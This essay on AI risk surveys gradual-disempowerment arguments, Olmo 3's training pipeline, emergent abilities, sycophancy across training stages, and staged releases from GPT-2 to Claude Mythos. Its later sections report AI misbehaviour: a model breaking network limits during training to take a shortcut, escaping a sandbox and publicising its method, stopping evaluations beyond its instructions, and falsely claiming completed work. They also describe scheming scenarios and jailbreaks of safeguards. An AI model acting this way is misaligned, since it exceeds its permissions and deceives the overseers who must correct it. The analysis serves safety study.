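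The two sides hardly disagree about suddenness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to automate AI research gradually, without a "singular, discontinuous moment". AI Futures Project agrees and says its model contains no discontinuities, only very fast growth. It compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher than the one beside it, and adds, "But you still wouldn't want to ski down it." Both sides therefore describe a continuous process, but they disagree about how fast it will be and so how long people will have to react.

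Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because chance sets a limit that good forecasters have almost reached. AI Futures Project saw no reason for that limit to lie at the human level. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. The prediction has held so far, but it could fail within a year.

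Narayanan and Kapoor have since shifted their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they still expect people and organizations to determine how fast its effects arrive.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis made the sharpest criticism of both scenarios, writing that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by an AI in the sixty years since Good's paper. Annual spending on research had grown from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI models, had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

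El Louadi's evidence against an intelligence explosion is weaker than it looks. Scores on MMLU can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. El Louadi also cites a smooth curve of progress as a sign that no explosion has begun, but the curve is calculated from the growth in computing power and a standard scaling law, so it would be smooth whatever the models were doing. METR found a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is the kind of break in the trend that El Louadi said was missing, at least at one company.

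El Louadi also argues that talk of extinction distracts the public from the power of a few companies, four of which control 90 percent of computing power. This concern fits *AI 2027* better than El Louadi acknowledges. In that story, a handful of people hold the last chance because so few organizations own the chips.

### Harms that add up

In the gradual accounts, no small group holds the last chance to prevent disaster. Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect each other, to explain how accumulative risk, as opposed to decisive risk, could build up. A small disturbance spreads through connections, grows as other parts react to it, and pushes the whole past a tipping point. Power cuts can happen this way, when one station fails and overloads the next.

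Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario for 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants feed people personalized propaganda. Criminals hijack internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones haven't appeared.

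These problems make each other worse. People who can't tell real evidence from fake find it hard to agree on what to do about unemployment, and governments that fear unrest watch their citizens more closely. No AI in the scenario has to be superintelligent or have goals. The opportunities to act are spread over many years and many people, such as bank supervisors and grid operators, who can each make one part of society a little more resilient, though few of them would think of their work as preventing a catastrophe.

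*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a risk that depends less on things breaking down. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do those jobs better and more cheaply, each company and each ministry has a reason to use it, and the need for people declines. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarizes the outcome as one in which people lose their jobs and their say in economic decisions, AI produces more and more of the culture, and politics ends with an efficient bureaucracy that no longer depends on voters. Everything may run smoothly the whole time. The last chance to change course comes while people still have enough collective weight, as workers and voters, to insist on something else.

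Both accounts call for regulators to look beyond individual models. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds for social risks, based on risk assessments, past trends and expert judgment, and revising them as AI and society change. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy's income goes to AI, separately from labor and other capital, and how far AI has taken over work such as drafting laws. Testing one model before its release would miss these changes, since the model could behave perfectly and still replace the last people in a department.

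Jedlička thinks both accounts leave out resistance. They describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts this, so society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. Expectations can also cause upheaval. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that superintelligence is near could set off a social conflict, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A decisive moment might then arrive before any AI was dangerous.

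The charge is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but their governments respond by watching them even more. Kulveit and colleagues answer it better, because their mechanism explains why resistance might stop working. A strike pressures an employer who needs the strikers, and it loses its force once machines can do the work. Resistance would then have to come early, before most people had felt much harm.

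### What would tell people to stop

Early resistance needs a trigger, and Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there wouldn't be one. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10 percent of the real participants did. According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it together and nobody feels foolish for leaving, and less because it tells people there is a fire. AI has no such signal, because after any advance some respected expert can say, perhaps sincerely, that general AI is still decades away. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

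AI that could do most human jobs might itself serve as the alarm if it were in use for some years before anything stronger existed. *AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt that an alarm would stop development. The leaked memo about Agent-4 works much like an alarm because everyone reads it at once, but in the race ending the committee goes ahead anyway.

People who wait for conclusive evidence can also wait too long. AI Futures Project recalls a March 3, 2020 article by the economist Tyler Cowen on two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast cases were multiplying, while "base-raters" answered that most of the time the world doesn't change quickly. Because base-raters are usually right, their advice is hard to ignore even when it is wrong.

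Slow harms make the problem worse, because they may never produce a striking event. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why such harms are easy to overlook: they are less noticeable than a catastrophe, their causes are hard to prove, and they take a long time to measure. Suppose someone keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind and reasonable, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would approve them all, even though over several months the person finds it harder and harder to consider any other explanation.

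Li and colleagues offer this as a possibility to investigate and don't measure how much attention each kind of risk receives. They add that repeated use can help people as well as harm them. They recommend studies that follow users over time, because even a large number of acceptable answers can't establish that a system is safe to use for years.

Governments could commit in advance to act when a chosen measurement passes a certain value. The measurement could be a test result for a single model, but for gradual disempowerment it would have to be something like the share of national income that goes to wages. That share falls for many reasons, so a government that didn't want to act could always blame a cause other than AI.

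## What happens during a training run

A government that commits to act on a model's test results has to decide when to run the tests. That depends on how the model changes during training, and leading companies publish little about this. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the data, code, logs and checkpoints of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Olmo 3 Think was made, a model with 32 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ai2 has newer models, including five small ones that it announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on November 30, 2026, but those are only text predictors, while the record of Olmo 3 continues to the finished assistant.

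### Olmo 3 from web pages to assistant

Ai2 trained the model on 1,024 H100 GPUs, a type of chip widely used for AI, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the tests of the finished model. At two dollars per chip per hour, that would cost 2.75 million dollars, not including Ai2's earlier research on models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

| Stage | Training material | Chips and time |
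|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web pages | 512 GPUs for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, with much more math and code | 512 GPUs per run, about 1.5 days |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens, about a third from long documents | 1,024 GPUs, about a day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.25 million examples of good answers | Four runs on 256 GPUs each, about two days with tests |
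| Preference training | Up to 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers | 64 GPUs per run, 18 hours of training spread over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 problems | 224 GPUs, about five days |

Ai2 made many of the decisions that shaped Olmo 3 before training began. It started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, adult content and foreign languages removed about 85 percent of them, and 9.7 billion remained after Ai2 also removed duplicates. The team sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To choose how much of each topic to include, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared the results, which led them to favor science, mathematics and software. They also repeated the best pages up to seven times and left out the worst.

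In each step of pretraining, the model predicts every next token in a batch of about 8 million tokens, and then the training algorithm adjusts the weights. At that batch size, training on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 650,000 steps. Ai2 saved checkpoints along the way and published them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports thousands of checkpoints for the previous generation of Olmo models, and the Japanese news site oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports 1,707 for the five Olmicro models.

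A model is hard to test in the middle of pretraining. Its scores depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, and they usually improve when developers lower it near the end. Ai2 could test the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 by making a copy and lowering the copy's learning rate to zero before testing it. This would have taken too much compute for the larger model, so the team averaged the weights of four checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, and tested the average. An inspector who tested a checkpoint without either adjustment might therefore underestimate what the model could do after a little more training.

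For midtraining, Ai2 tried 25 sources of mathematical text in about 80 short experiments and tested whole data mixtures in five rounds. It trained the 32-billion-weight model twice on the final mixture, with different random seeds, and averaged the two sets of weights because the average did better than either. In supervised fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates, compared the results on its tests, and asked the best candidates a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. It then combined two fine-tuned checkpoints into the model used for the next stage.

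Ai2 does preference training with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model two answers to the same question and adjusts it toward the better one. Ai2 got the better answers from a fairly strong model and the worse ones from a much weaker one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards those that solve a math problem, pass tests of computer code or follow exact instructions. For ordinary conversation, another language model scores the answers.

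Ai2 could revise even its decision to end training. After releasing Olmo 3, the team resumed the reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, again on 224 GPUs, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its score on a difficult instruction-following test rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The model was still improving when Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they had no more computing power to spare.

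People therefore inspected Olmo 3 many times and decided each time how to continue. These inspections could have served as oversight, but Ai2 used the tests to choose the best candidate, and nothing in its account suggests that a bad result would have ended the project. The 43 tests it used for the text predictor mainly cover mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. Ai2 reports safety scores only from supervised fine-tuning onward, when 47 of the 56 days had passed. That is defensible for a model this size, which is much less capable than the leading ones. A company training a far stronger model would have more reason to look for dangerous abilities during pretraining.

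### Crashes and restarts

The 56 days include a good deal of lost time. Preference training took days longer than planned because the cluster was unstable, and similar problems took up at least one of the five days of reinforcement learning. Larger clusters fail more often. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining its largest model on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

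An earlier Meta team published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model that it trained on 992 GPUs over about two months, ending in January 2022. The engineers on duty restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimated that it had also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Some restarts were needed because a machine had failed, and others because the model had started to get worse. In the second case, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They made some of these choices by trial and error during the run.

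Stopping a training run is thus routine, and a developer with a recent checkpoint loses little work. If Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it would have had a new one about every hour and a half. A developer who pauses for a safety test mainly loses time on expensive chips, which still matters when a competitor is close behind.

But an interruption gives people a chance to intervene only if somebody looks at the model. The OPT-175B engineers often had to look, because they restarted the run themselves. By the time of Llama 3, Meta had automated recovery so well that software restarted the run after almost all of the hundreds of interruptions in the 54 days, and only three needed significant manual work.

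### What it means for a model to run

The 32 billion weights of Olmo 3 are stored in a file of about 64 gigabytes, at two bytes each. The model computes nothing until a program copies the file onto chips and gives the model some text. The program then calculates the next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

Training also requires running the model, since the algorithm can't correct a prediction that the model hasn't made. Olmo 3 first ran at step one of pretraining, when its weights were random and it couldn't complete a sentence. For most of pretraining, Ai2 kept 16 copies of the weights, each spread over 64 GPUs, and combined what the copies had learned at every step. If step one counts as switching the model on, engineers switched on 16 copies at once.

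For reinforcement learning, Ai2 used 28 computers with eight GPUs each. Twenty each ran a copy of the model that wrote answers, often more than 10,000 tokens long, and the other eight used the scored answers to adjust the weights. When new weights were ready, Ai2 sent them to the 20 copies without waiting for the copies to finish writing, so a copy could begin an answer with one set of weights and complete it with another. This made training up to four times as fast without hurting accuracy, but it left no clear boundary between the old model and the new one.

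The half-finished model also had some effect on other computers, because Ai2 ran its programs on a commercial cloud service to check whether they worked. Developers who train agents go further and let a model use its tools during training. A model can therefore take actions before anyone considers it finished, and those actions can do damage if the developer has set up the system badly.

No single point in Olmo 3's development clearly matches the activation scene in a film. At step one the model was running but produced gibberish. After supervised fine-tuning it could hold a conversation, but by then it had been running for nearly seven weeks. The public could first use it on release day, although its weights hadn't changed since the last test. Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3*, criticizes the common habit of treating language models as "snapshots" of a long development process. An activation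 scene goes further by presenting one such snapshot as the model's beginning.

### Ten correct tokens in a row

The lack of a start-up moment doesn't rule out sudden changes in ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better. They mostly compared separate models of different sizes, so their graphs don't show one model improving suddenly. The results still worry safety researchers, because a developer who trains a larger model might get a dangerous ability that no earlier model showed signs of.

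Part of the explanation is how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
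| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the score for whole answers rises only from almost nothing to 11 percent. As accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the score reaches 90 percent. Someone who looked only at whole answers would think the model had been useless for a long time and then suddenly became good, although it had been improving all along. The effect is stronger for longer answers. If an answer needs 100 correct tokens, an accuracy of 0.95 per token produces less than 1 percent correct answers, 0.99 produces 37 percent, and 0.999 produces 90 percent.

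Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in a 2023 paper, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" When they counted the wrong digits in arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sharp jump became a fairly smooth curve. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, came from two scoring methods that give no credit for a near miss. Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned in 2022 that strict scoring could hide gradual progress.

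Ai2 put the same idea to practical use. Small models often score no better than chance on hard tests, which makes the tests useless for comparing early experiments. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured the probability a model gave to a correct answer written in advance. They took the negative logarithm of this probability and divided it by the answer's length in bytes. If the model gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, the result is one bit per byte. If the probability rises to 1 in 32, the result falls to half a bit per byte. In both cases the model would probably write a different answer, so an ordinary test would record two failures and miss the improvement.

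A score can also change abruptly for reasons that have little to do with ability. In one midtraining experiment, Ai2 included in the training data the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The model started putting these markers in its answers, which disrupted the automatic grading, and its score on a set of school math problems fell from 49 percent to zero. When Ai2 used ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46 percent. Testers need to read some of a model's answers before deciding that it has gained or lost an ability.

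The ten-token example explains why a jump may surprise people, but the jump still matters. A program with one wrong line may not run at all. If an attack on a computer network requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each one right 80 percent of the time will usually fail, and one that reaches 99 percent will usually succeed. What matters to the network's owners is the score for whole answers, though accuracy per token can give them earlier warning.

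The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but in real answers they often aren't. A wrong first step can spoil everything after it. Some problems depend on a single idea, and once a model has it, the remaining tokens are easy. In such cases the model might really improve all at once, and giving credit for partly correct answers wouldn't make the curve smooth.

### Changes that remain sudden

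Some experiments have found abrupt changes that don't depend on strict scoring. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. One network memorized nearly all its training examples within 1,000 steps but did badly on examples it hadn't seen. After nearly a million steps, it solved the unseen examples almost perfectly too. The researchers called this "grokking". Anyone who stopped testing after 100,000 steps would have concluded that the network would never learn the general rule.

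Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a similar network in 2023 and worked out how it added numbers. It used sines and cosines to turn addition into rotation around a circle. They then measured how strongly this method was present at each checkpoint and found that it had been growing gradually well before the results on unseen examples suddenly improved. However, they knew what to measure only because they had first analyzed the finished network, so nobody could have used this kind of measurement as a warning the first time.

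The best-known example in language models is the formation of induction heads, parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Sarah Connor" and "Sarah" appears again, an induction head makes "Connor" more likely. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that these heads formed during a short period early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change appeared as a small bump in the curve of average prediction error. That measure is smooth and gives credit for near misses, so the change can't be a product of the scoring method.

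Olmo 3 would have reached the same number of tokens somewhere between steps 300 and 600. If its induction heads formed at about that point, they could have finished forming before a checkpoint at step 1,000. A model at this stage can't do much harm, but the example shows that a real change can happen between two saved copies. Nobody knows whether the abilities that would make a model dangerous develop this way. Grokking is clearest in tiny networks trained on one artificial task, and a large model learns thousands of skills whose sudden changes may average out. Wiggers (2026) notes in *Introducing Olmicro* that researchers have used the public checkpoints of Pythia, a set of models from 2023, to study how models memorize information and develop new capabilities. Few commercial developers publish the checkpoints that such studies need.

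Developers can also cause a jump on purpose. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 scored 23.5 on Ai2's group of math tests after pretraining and 59.8 after midtraining, which used less than 2 percent as much text as pretraining. Ai2 had filled that text with mathematics, including new problems modeled on the practice questions for one of the tests, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with that kind of question. The score then fell to 54.4 during long-context training. The large increase followed Ai2's change to the training data, so testers would have known when to expect it.

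### When unwanted behavior appears

Researchers can use the same checkpoints to find out when a model picks up bad habits. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Many researchers have blamed it on preference training, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open models, including the version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights. The percentages for Olmo 3 show how often it gave a sycophantic response after each stage:

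| Test | Text predictor | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Across the three models and three tests, Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92 percent of its level after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They conclude that most sycophancy comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that developers should examine their own choice of data before blaming users' preferences.

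This is good evidence against preference training as the main cause, but Olmo 3 did not follow the average. All three of its sycophancy scores rose between supervised fine-tuning and the final model. Agreement with the user's opinions rose by almost 14 points, mostly during reinforcement learning, the last stage. The text predictor's scores are also harder to interpret, because it hasn't yet learned to answer as an assistant and may agree just by continuing the text in the same spirit. Sycophancy in Olmo 3 has no single starting point, and each test shows it developing differently.

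Preference training weakened Olmo's resistance to harmful requests. In September 2026 Ai2 described work by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, which found that preference training made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to give dangerous instructions if the user presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual training examples in which the "better" answer complied with a harmful request and the "worse" one discouraged the model from answering. A related paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), also reports worse results on HarmBench and XSTest, two public tests of a model's safeguards, after preference training.

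Ai2's own safety scores were a much weaker warning. Olmo 3 Instruct is a version that answers without writing out its reasoning. During preference training, its score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 in the larger size and rose from 89.5 to 89.9 in the smaller one. An average over many kinds of request can stay almost the same while the model gets worse at handling one of them.

Goodfire also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The stories are harmless, but frequent testing wouldn't have revealed the change, because tests cover only behaviors someone has thought of, and nobody would have thought of this one. Goodfire found it by analyzing the training data to predict which behaviors the data would strengthen. This requires access to the data, which outside inspectors of commercial models seldom have.

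Some unwanted behavior seems to appear abruptly. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers found a short period of training in which the models' internal workings changed direction, and linked it to a similarly sharp change in behavior. Because they chose the harmful examples deliberately, the experiment shows that such a transition is possible but doesn't show that ordinary training often produces one.

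### How often to test

How often to test a model depends on how quickly it improves. Suppose its error rate per token halves each week of training, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, weekly tests would show scores of 11, 35, 60, 78 and 88 percent. Someone who tested only in the first and last weeks would see 11 and 88, and might believe the ability had arrived all at once. If the developer had set a limit of 50 percent, those two tests would reveal that the model had passed it more than two weeks late, while weekly tests would reveal it within a week.

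Calendar time is a poor way to set the interval between tests, because developers can change the speed of training. Ai2 doubled the number of GPUs after nine and a half days, so a weekly test would have covered about twice as much training from then on. The trigger points in the EU's code of practice can also depend on the computing power used or the stage of development, which avoids this problem. Each change of stage deserves its own test, because new data or rewards can alter a model quickly, as midtraining did with Olmo 3's performance in mathematics.

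Testing everything at every checkpoint would take too much computing. While Ai2 was developing its post-training methods, tests took between 10 and 20 percent of its computing budget, partly because a model that reasons at length takes a long time to answer. A developer could frequently run measurements that need little computing, such as the probability of a correct answer, and save the full set of tests for when training enters a new stage or these measurements change faster than expected.

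Developers can also use saved checkpoints to find out when a finished model's bad behavior appeared. With 650 checkpoints, a developer can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten tests are enough to narrow this down to the interval between two checkpoints, provided the behavior didn't come and go. The developer can then return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training, but can't undo anything that copies of the model did in the meantime. This matters more when those copies have access to tools and the internet.

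## Staged release from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

After training a model, a developer still has to decide who may use it, for what, and how soon. OpenAI experimented publicly with this decision in 2019 when it released GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. Anthropic faced a harder decision in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both companies released their models in stages, but OpenAI started by giving everyone weaker versions, while Anthropic started by giving a few organizations a strong version. The two methods differ most in how much access the company can later withdraw.

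### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but published only a small version with 124 million weights, not the full model with about 1.5 billion. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It also withheld the code and the training data, which Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) called an unusual step.

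According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI began using the term "staged release" only in May, when it published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. A version with 774 million followed in August. OpenAI then planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version changed its mind. Each stage gave the company a chance to review the risks before the next.

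In the meantime OpenAI watched public forums, where it saw people discussing misuse but found no strong evidence that anyone had done much of it. It also shared the larger versions with researchers at four universities. A team at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's articles. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

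OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, and warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of human text and 95 percent of machine text, and 100 of 10,000 posts are written by a machine. It would flag 95 of those posts and 495 written by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, 2019. The last delay had served more as practice than as protection, because others had already caught up. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had since released larger models, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

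Some researchers had called the original decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to check the work. The quiet nine months don't show who was right. GPT-2 may have been harmless from the start, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or the misuse may have happened where OpenAI wasn't looking.

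OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so it couldn't undo any release. If the 355-million-parameter version had caused a wave of spam, the company could have held back the larger ones, but the spammers would have kept the model they had.

### Internal use as the first stage

A developer's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before public release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, and testing just before release is too late to address dangers that arise earlier. Thieves can steal the model's weights, employees can misuse it in secret, and the model may pursue unintended goals while the company is training or using it.

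METR also ranks the steps by how easily a company can reverse them. A company can take a model off the market or tell its staff to stop using it, and the risk from that use ends. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if the company never trains or runs the model again. By this argument, a company needs good security before training ends.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, made a related case in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In one scenario, a company unknowingly uses a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, for AI research. The model could then gather resources and influence its successors without anyone noticing. In a second scenario, AI speeds up a company's research so much that the company gains enormous power before governments or the public find out. Apollo recommends testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which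 employees get access, and setting up a board to oversee internal use. Both scenarios were hypothetical in April 2025, but within 15 months two companies had reported milder problems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, sometimes broke through network restrictions during training and downloaded data from the internet that let it take a shortcut. It succeeded in about one training episode in 10,000. So the model had acted on the outside world, in a small way, before anyone had decided to use it for anything.

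Anthropic used to let employees work with a new version as soon as its tests during training looked good. Mythos Preview seemed so capable that the company added a 24-hour review, the first it had required before internal use. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of tests at once, including replaying a week of real coding requests. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The team found no sign of coherent unwanted goals, although the model sometimes falsely claimed to have completed steps or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Research leaders approved internal use, which began on February 24, 2026.

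Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. It also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation. Despite a warning to be careful, it stopped all the similar evaluations that colleagues were running.

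The 24-hour review had missed the worst of this behavior. Anthropic says this happened because its automated tests couldn't imitate very long working sessions, a small group of testers couldn't try as many situations as the whole staff, and the one-day deadline drew attention to the most blatant failures. Rare behavior is also hard to catch in any short test. If a model does something dangerous once in a million sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Over a million sessions of ordinary work, the chance rises to about 63 percent.

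A review can therefore catch common faults, but a company will probably find the rare ones only while people are using the model. Monitoring is then part of the test, and being able to stop quickly matters more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a stop. During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught, and paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, changed the training, and added monitoring that follows a whole course of action instead of single steps. It also gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access.

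OpenAI reported this afterward, on July 20, 2026. Internal use gives a company a good intervention window because it can cut off its own staff immediately. But outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them, so they can't press it to act on a problem they haven't heard about.

### One model under two names

The public heard about Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and reported that more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also received access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so outside use also began before the announcement.

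| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces access for about 50 organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more |
| June 9 | Fable 5 opens to the public, and Mythos 5 to program partners |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns, with Mythos 5 restored for some US organizations |
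| October 6 | Security teams can apply for three levels of access |

Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic said it limited access to the model so that the organizations that maintain such software could repair it before attackers had comparable models.

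Outside testers had also tried an early version. According to Anthropic, it completed a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no other leading model had completed. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured test environment with up-to-date software.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* accuses Anthropic of copying OpenAI's old methods by advertising a danger while keeping the model from nearly everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a general precaution because it didn't know what the effects would be, whereas anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos to attack most of the world's software if Anthropic had released it. The evidence favors Mowshowitz. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing*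 (2026) that its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within two months. Anthropic gained publicity from this, but maintainers still had to patch the flaws.

In June Anthropic began varying what each group could do with the model, as well as who could use it. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable has classifiers, separate AI programs that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

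Anthropic gave the security partners Mythos 5 without the classifiers for hacking. It planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry classifiers removed and the hacking ones left in place. Before the launch, Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

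Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

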